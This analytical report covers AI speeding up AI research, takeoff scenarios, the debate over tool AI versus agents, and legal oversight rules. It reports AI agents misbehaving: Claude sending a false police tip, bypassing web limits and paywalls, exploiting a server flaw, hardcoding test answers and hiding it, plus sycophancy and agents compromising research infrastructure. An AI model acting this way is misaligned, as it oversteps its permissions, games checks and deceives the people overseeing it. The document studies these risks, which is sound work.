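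The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

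| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress (earlier rate = 1) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes mattered more in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Epoch AI separately found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

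Anthropic's unreleased models continue the faster trend, which doesn't fit the idea that the acceleration was a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that someone who looked only at public models could explain the data by one large advance, Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index also measures tasks with clear answers, while models remain weaker at judgement. Scores on many of its benchmarks are close to the maximum.

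EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for the share of tasks in this kind of research that agents finished without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and October, agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The agents have improved more than the table shows if researchers now delegate harder tasks of the same length, and less if researchers have learned to delegate only what agents do well.

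### Assistance or autonomy?

Very little of this is assistance in the strict sense, because an agent that finishes a four-hour task unaided is autonomous for those four hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 days for every day a person worked.

But people still direct the research. Over the previous six months, they had needed to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' output, and researchers decided which ideas to pursue and which results to believe. At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might. Most of the speed-up so far therefore comes from supervised agents and from autonomous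 work on small pieces of larger projects.

This supports Christiano's view, at least for AI research. AI that can't yet replace researchers seems to have doubled the pace of progress at one leading company. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's safety case for not considering that research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

How close researchers are to being replaced depends on how much AI multiplies their work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires far more than doubling researchers' speed:

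1. Progress comes from both more computing and better software. If each contributed half of earlier progress and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Better software requires both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, and progress is proportional to the square root of each, researchers' work has to increase by a factor of four to nine.
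3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more work. This brings Cotra's estimate to roughly ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve, but a survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller one. The median researcher there would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing, to keep the best coding agents. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. The answer about computing implies a multiplier of about 1.4, under Cotra's assumption that researchers and computing matter equally.

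These are hypothetical answers from another company, and people may be reluctant to say they would trade away their colleagues. Self-reports have also erred in the other direction, as in METR's first coding trial. Still, the gap between 1.4 and 12 means nobody outside these companies can say with confidence how much human work remains.

The second step of Cotra's argument, which matters most, assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between researchers' work and computing for experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited work by AI researchers could at most double the pace of software progress, so it couldn't produce the threefold increase in the example. If METR's estimate is right, either researchers' work can replace experiments fairly easily or AI also helps researchers get more out of each experiment.

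Thomas Kwa of METR considers a different bottleneck, the researchers' own non-coding work. If they spent half their time coding before AI, and each piece of code still requires the same amount of other work, even instant coding could at most double their code output. If a company's code output rises by much more than that, AI must be speeding up other work too, or many of the extra lines don't matter much for research. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

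### Rivalry between AI developers

An ordinary firm can often stop at good assistive tools without losing much, especially if it has a fixed amount of work. AI developers have much less reason to stop there, because each research result raises new questions that a rival may answer first.

Suppose human review slows a developer's research by 10 percent. After a year, the developer is 1.2 months behind an otherwise equal rival that skips the review. If AI has doubled the pace of research, that 1.2-month gap represents as much progress as 2.4 months did before. As supervised agents speed up research, the remaining human checks can therefore put a company further behind its rivals, even if the checks take no longer. If both companies kept the review, neither would fall behind the other.

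The companies act as if such differences matter. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's report to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The Rundown AI points out that developers can use their best models internally before anyone else has access, so a lead in models can turn into a lead in research.

Leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules while his company described how it was speeding up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in the same month. Both may be sincere and still not want to slow down unless their competitors do too.

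A company can briefly hold back on its own. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. But restrictions on one model don't necessarily slow research as a whole. When OpenAI moved its Astra models to a more secure environment in August, the computing power used for them fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models used about 85 percent of the freed computing power, so total use barely changed in the training work that OpenAI examined.

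### Signs of a smooth or a sudden takeoff

A sudden takeoff requires progress to speed up further research enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so fast research alone is not sufficient. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the last, and the latest took 12 months.

| What limits research | Growth in research effort per doubling of efficiency | Length of the next three doublings |
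|---|---|---|
| Nothing but AI's own work | 2 times | 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months |
| AI's work and a fixed supply of computing, equally | 1.4 times | 12.7, 13.5 and 14.3 months |
| Mainly people | 1.2 times | 15, 18.8 and 23.4 months |

In the first row, progress keeps accelerating without more computing or staff. In the other rows it slows, unless developers add more of whatever is scarce or better software lets experiments use less of it. The numbers are invented, but they show why two people can accept METR's estimate and still expect different takeoffs. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds and the trend continues. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and says computing may matter more as other limits weaken.

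The most informative sign would be a change in the pace of improvement. If Anthropic's models keep improving at about twice the old rate, supervised agents have provided a large gain, but the work still left to people now limits it. If the rate instead rises to three and then four times the old one without faster growth in computing power, progress is compounding.

Average success rates are a poorer guide because a project consists of many tasks. For example, a project might require five tasks in a row, each with the same chance of success.

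| Success rate per task | Chance of finishing the project unaided |
|---|---|
| 23 percent | 0.06 percent |
| 46 percent | 2 percent |
| 70 percent | 17 percent |
| 90 percent | 59 percent |
| 97 percent | 86 percent |

Doubling the success rate on each task from 23 to 46 percent barely changes the chance of finishing a whole project, but raising it from 70 to 90 percent more than triples that chance. As with chains of steps in a firm, smooth progress on tasks can lead to an abrupt change in who does the work. It is therefore most important to track the weakest abilities a project needs, such as choosing research directions and judging surprising results. If these improve slowly, people will remain the bottleneck even after agents can do all the coding.

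Most of these signs would appear first inside AI companies. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed that threshold.

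The change would probably show up later in the economy. Only 37 percent of organisations in McKinsey's survey reported any effect of AI on profits, in the same year that progress at Anthropic apparently doubled in speed. If that gap persists, growth statistics will be a poor measure of how close AI is to doing research without people.

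## The argument for building tools and not agents

One way to avoid a sudden takeoff would be to build no autonomous agents. The best-known version of this idea is in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of a research group that wanted to design a safe autonomous AI. Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the group had overlooked the safer option of building an AI that works out what to do but leaves people to carry it out.

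### An AI that works like a map

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion post, quotes the argument in full. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool describes it to the user, along with its likely results and the alternatives. Broken into steps, the argument runs:

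1. In nearly all software, working out the best action and carrying it out are separate steps.
2. Programmers can therefore replace the second step with a report to the user.
3. A program that only reports has no aim that it could advance by misleading the user.
4. People who see the options and the reasons for them can reject a dangerous plan.

Karnofsky concluded that even a very general AI could be "extraordinarily useful" as a tool and far safer than an agent. He also expected most advanced AI to be tools, because most software already worked that way.

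To the objection that a tool may need more data, he replied that it can recommend collecting it and explain why, and that people can stop reviewing such requests once review has proved unnecessary. To the objection that somebody may build an agent to get ahead of rivals, he replied that the remedy is security measures that stop reckless people, since they would ignore any theory of how to make agents safe.

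The first two steps hold for a route planner and for an AI that estimates the probability of a disease from an X-ray. The evidence for the fourth step is weaker. Radiologists who saw such estimates were no more accurate on average, because they misjudged how much weight to give them.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the group Karnofsky was criticising, disputed the third and fourth steps. A chess computer may recommend moving a pawn, but its full reason is a search through billions of possible continuations, which nobody can read. Similarly, an AI may propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people can't tell by looking at the sequence whether the protein will fold as promised. They can test it in a laboratory, but few plans for a company or a country can be tested as cheaply.

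Designers could instruct the AI to give only plans that people understand. It would then choose its explanations for their effect on the reader, which brings back the risk of manipulation. If the AI is scored on the accuracy of the user's beliefs, it can raise its score by making a prediction that comes true because the user believes it. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a reader, the AI tells a patient that death is certain, and the patient's despair causes the death.

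This objection applies to chatbots, because companies train them partly on people's reactions to their answers, but not to Google Maps, which isn't scored on what drivers believe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot flatter users, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The chatbot took no action in the world, but its advice still had a bad influence on some users.

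Yudkowsky also disputed that tools are the normal form of software. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and factory robots move, all without a person approving each step. In his view, programmers involve people only where human advice is worth the effort of getting it.

### When the best plan is to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a good enough planner would by itself undermine the distinction between tools and agents. If a user asks a tool for the best plan to reach some goal, the plan may use any of the user's resources, and the AI is one of the most powerful. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to let the AI pursue it directly, or to consult the AI so often and follow its advice so closely that the result is the same.

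An AI that only gives advice can propose building an agent without scheming to do so. Suppose a shopkeeper asks it how to keep 5,000 prices just below those of a rival whose prices change every hour. A sensible answer is to build an agent, in this case a program that checks the rival's prices, gets new prices from the AI and updates the website.

One commenter replied that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would have no reason to create an agent, just as Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when asked about Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. Armstrong's argument holds for broad goals but not for narrow questions, and in either case a person still has to accept the plan.

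People often accept the step from tool to agent. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator described writing a program that answers a question, then giving it the power to act once its answers were reliable. The administrator called this a natural progression in automation, and added that learning to do it safely had taken many errors.

### Do agents also learn better?

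The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will probably win, partly because having a person approve each step makes the work slower and more expensive. The spread of coding agents since 2025 supports this, although supervised agents have spread further than autonomous ones.

The other reason is that agents can learn more from the same number of examples, because they choose what to learn from. For example, an AI might have to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 units. If it gets results for randomly chosen doses, it needs roughly 1,000 of them to find the threshold to within one unit. If it can pick each dose itself, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs only 10. In general, for an error of ε, the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε when they are chosen at random and with log(1/ε) when the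 AI chooses them.

Branwen adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool and sometimes beat it. Branwen notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The drug example also shows that a tool could get much of this advantage. An AI that only recommends the next dose learns just as much from ten experiments if people carry them out. Relying on people becomes impractical when learning takes millions of attempts. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself. But it played those games inside a computer, and a developer could still release the finished program as a tool that shows a player the best move. Branwen's other examples, such as choosing training images or designing a network, also don't require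 the AI to act outside the developer's machines.

So the learning argument is strong for how developers train AI and weaker for how people use it, but training and use may be hard to separate. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code and, according to users, sometimes hid this. Even if it only makes suggestions, a system with that habit can mislead people, which Karnofsky's third step rules out.

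Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued in 2023 that a model's intelligence comes almost entirely from learning to predict text, which used about 99.9 percent of the computing power. In his view, the training and instructions that turn the model into a chatbot or a trading agent are a thin layer on top. Intelligence and agency are then separate properties, so a society could have a great deal of intelligence and decide case by case where to add agency.

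Barak's point has weakened because developers now spend much more computing power training models to complete tasks. A thin layer would also be easy for anyone to add. He wasn't arguing for a ban on agents, and he said he wasn't claiming that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits.

### General ability from many limited services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an alternative to the single all-purpose agent in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He observed that people want particular results, such as a translation, a bridge design or a diagnosis. An AI service can outperform any person at one of these tasks and still have a fixed budget, a deadline and no aims beyond the task. AI services can also develop new services. A large enough collection of them can therefore do whatever a general agent could, including AI research, without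 any single system pursuing long-term goals.

Drexler's services can take actions such as driving a car to an address or fixing a bug overnight, so many of them are autonomous agents as this report uses the term. He wants to avoid only open-ended goals, so his proposal gives up far less economic value than Karnofsky's.

So far, Drexler has been wrong to expect that specialised systems would share work that a few general models now do. But people mostly use these models as he described, for one task at a time. His scheme works less well for jobs that have no natural end, such as running a company's advertising. A manager can divide that job into weekly tasks, but if another AI sets each week's task, the services together form an agent with a long-term goal. Drexler doesn't deny such dangers. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes of concerns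 about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated".

### The proposal today

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has the most developed plan for an AI that is not an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues call it Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. It is designed to explain the world, not to imitate or please people as today's models are trained to do. In June 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

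Scientist AI could help researchers directly, and it could also act as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability is too high. Suppose an agent attempts a million actions, of which 100 would do harm, and the guardrail blocks 99 percent of the harmful actions and 1 percent of the harmless ones. One harmful action would get through. People could review the roughly 10,100 blocked actions, which are about 1 percent of the total, and most of the benefit of autonomy would remain.

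These numbers are invented, and the guardrail would do worse if an agent learned to find actions the guardrail misjudges. Bengio and his colleagues say only that a focus on non-agentic AI "may enable the benefits" of AI innovation without the risks. They have not yet shown that a system trained this way can match the best agents at science.

The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, go further, claiming that controllable tools can provide most of what people want from AI. Tegmark's examples include medical research and safer roads. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre objects only to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence, and accepts those with only two. He would enforce this with limits on computing power and strict liability for developers whose systems combine all three.

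This definition of a tool makes Tegmark and Aguirre's claim more plausible, because it includes driverless taxis, which are autonomous but can only drive. It excludes the general agents that could take over office work and research, where the largest gains occur in economic models. Tegmark and Aguirre argue from examples of things worth having and don't estimate how much output society would give up. They could still be right that people would get most of what they care about, even if the economy grew much more slowly.

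In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and stay under human control. They don't want to prohibit agents, and they list many forms of control that don't require a person to approve every action, such as audits, limits on what a system can access, and automatic shutdown. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. In their view, trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would do a lot of harm by reducing competition and making society more fragile.

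They also think firms have good commercial reasons not to deploy agents they can't control. The VentureBeat surveys give this mixed support. Firms seem to be growing more cautious, but many have already had AI fail in front of customers.

### Three hard cases

The word "tool" covers different systems in these proposals.

| | Karnofsky | Aguirre | Drexler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation app | Tool | Acceptable | Service |
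| Driverless taxi | Agent | Acceptable, because it only drives | Service |
| Coding agent that asks before each action | Tool, if the person really decides | Probably acceptable | Service |
| General agent that works alone overnight on one task | Agent | Not acceptable if capable enough | Service |
| General agent told to increase a firm's profits | Agent | Not acceptable if capable enough | Outside the scheme |

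How much the proposal would give up depends mostly on whether it allows supervised coding agents. These agents accounted for most of the extra commits on GitHub, so a rule that allowed only code suggestions would lose most of that gain.

Yet the same product can be either a tool or an agent, because users of Claude Code can approve each action or let it run without asking. A better test might be what the system can do before a person reviews its work. An agent with no internet access that edits a copy of the code and submits its changes for review has done a lot of work but hasn't yet affected anybody else. If the same agent can publish the result or send emails, the review may come too late.

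The second case is a tool whose advice people always follow. Branwen describes drivers who obey navigation apps as "appendages" of the software. The apps can make traffic worse for everybody through an effect known as Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel between two towns by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes one minute per 100 cars. If the drivers split evenly, each trip takes 45 + 20 = 65 minutes. Then an app finds an instant shortcut that connects the two narrow roads. For each driver the shortcut is faster whatever the others do, so the app recommends it to all 4,000, and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

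Drivers who follow a navigation app can congest a route even though each of them is free to ignore the app and each recommendation is correct for the person who receives it. Leaving the final decision to individuals protects them against advice that is bad for them, but not against the combined effect of advice to millions of people. An autonomous system that assigned routes could do better by splitting the drivers evenly between two routes.

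In the third case, a program of only a few lines sends a goal to a language model, carries out the step that the model suggests, sends back the result and repeats. The model only answers questions, but the model and the program together are an agent. Karnofsky argued that programmers can replace acting with reporting, and this program replaces reporting with acting. Models are now good enough for this to work, which they were not in 2023.

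The same loop could turn a Scientist AI into an agent if its owner asked which action would most probably achieve a goal and then carried out the answer. The design might remove the danger of an AI developing its own aims, but not the danger of people using it as an agent to pursue theirs.

### What agents did on real websites

Incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 show what can go wrong when no person reviews an AI's decision before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web access.

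In the best-known case, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms.

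Claude sent the tip on 18 July, but the police didn't learn of it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour it found as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

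An assistant could have written the same false tip, but a person would have had to read it, copy it into the form and submit it, which hardly anyone would have done. When an assistant can't open a page, the user finds out and decides what to do next, whereas an agent may try to get in another way. A human check would probably have helped less with the software flaw, since many users wouldn't recognise the command as an intrusion.

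The incidents also show how hard it is to find such errors afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of Claude's work and missed one of the four cases. It then searched 481 million records, which was too many for people to read, so it used an automatic filter and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained.

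This evidence shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. Anthropic judged that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact", and it hasn't published a per-task failure rate to compare with human error rates. The cases come from tests and internal use, where people may set stranger tasks than customers do. But Anthropic took months to notice them, even though it watches its agents more closely than most firms can.

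Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for internal evaluations. The agents can still work alone, but their mistakes stay inside Anthropic's systems. This is a middle course between tools and unrestricted agents. Losing web access matters little in a test, but it would matter far more in a business whose agents exist to deal with customers and suppliers.

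### Could a rule hold the line?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. Article 14 covers "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and running critical infrastructure. Developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they rely on it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

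Article 14 doesn't require AI to remain a tool, since an agent may act first as long as a person can step in. Oversight has to match the system's risk and autonomy, which implies that some systems will be quite autonomous. Most coding and office agents aren't high-risk, so the article doesn't cover them. Its rule on identifying people remotely, for example by their faces, comes closest to Karnofsky's proposal. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

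Such a rule is easy to write for one kind of decision with a clear moment of action. It is much harder to apply to an agent that takes thousands of small steps, few of which matter by themselves. A person who had to confirm every step would soon stop reading them. If she had to confirm only the important ones, somebody would have to identify those in advance, and the tip form shows how easily a list of forbidden actions can leave one out. A list of permitted actions is safer, but the agent can then do less.

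EU data protection law restricts decisions made about people solely by computer. The German credit agency Schufa argued that it only supplied scores, while banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A firm therefore can't escape the restriction just by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

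Regulators would still have to find out whether people really decide. A high approval rate is weak evidence either way, because the AI may simply be right. As a better test, a regulator could require firms to plant known errors in an agent's work and record how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test screeners this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screeners notice. If reviewers caught only 5 percent of the planted errors, the firm would be running an autonomous agent, even if its employees' job titles suggested otherwise.

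The short program that turns a model into an agent by running it in a loop is the hardest thing to regulate. A company that sells access to its model can look for customers who do this, but it has no control over models that anyone can download and run. Competition also gives firms a reason to use agents, and countries that don't restrict them would attract some of the work.

A rule is easier to enforce at the point where an action takes effect. For example, European payment law already requires customers to authenticate most electronic payments, whether a person or a program prepared them. A bank can refuse a payment without knowing what kind of AI requested it. But most online forms have no stronger check than a spam filter, which was all the Philadelphia police website had.
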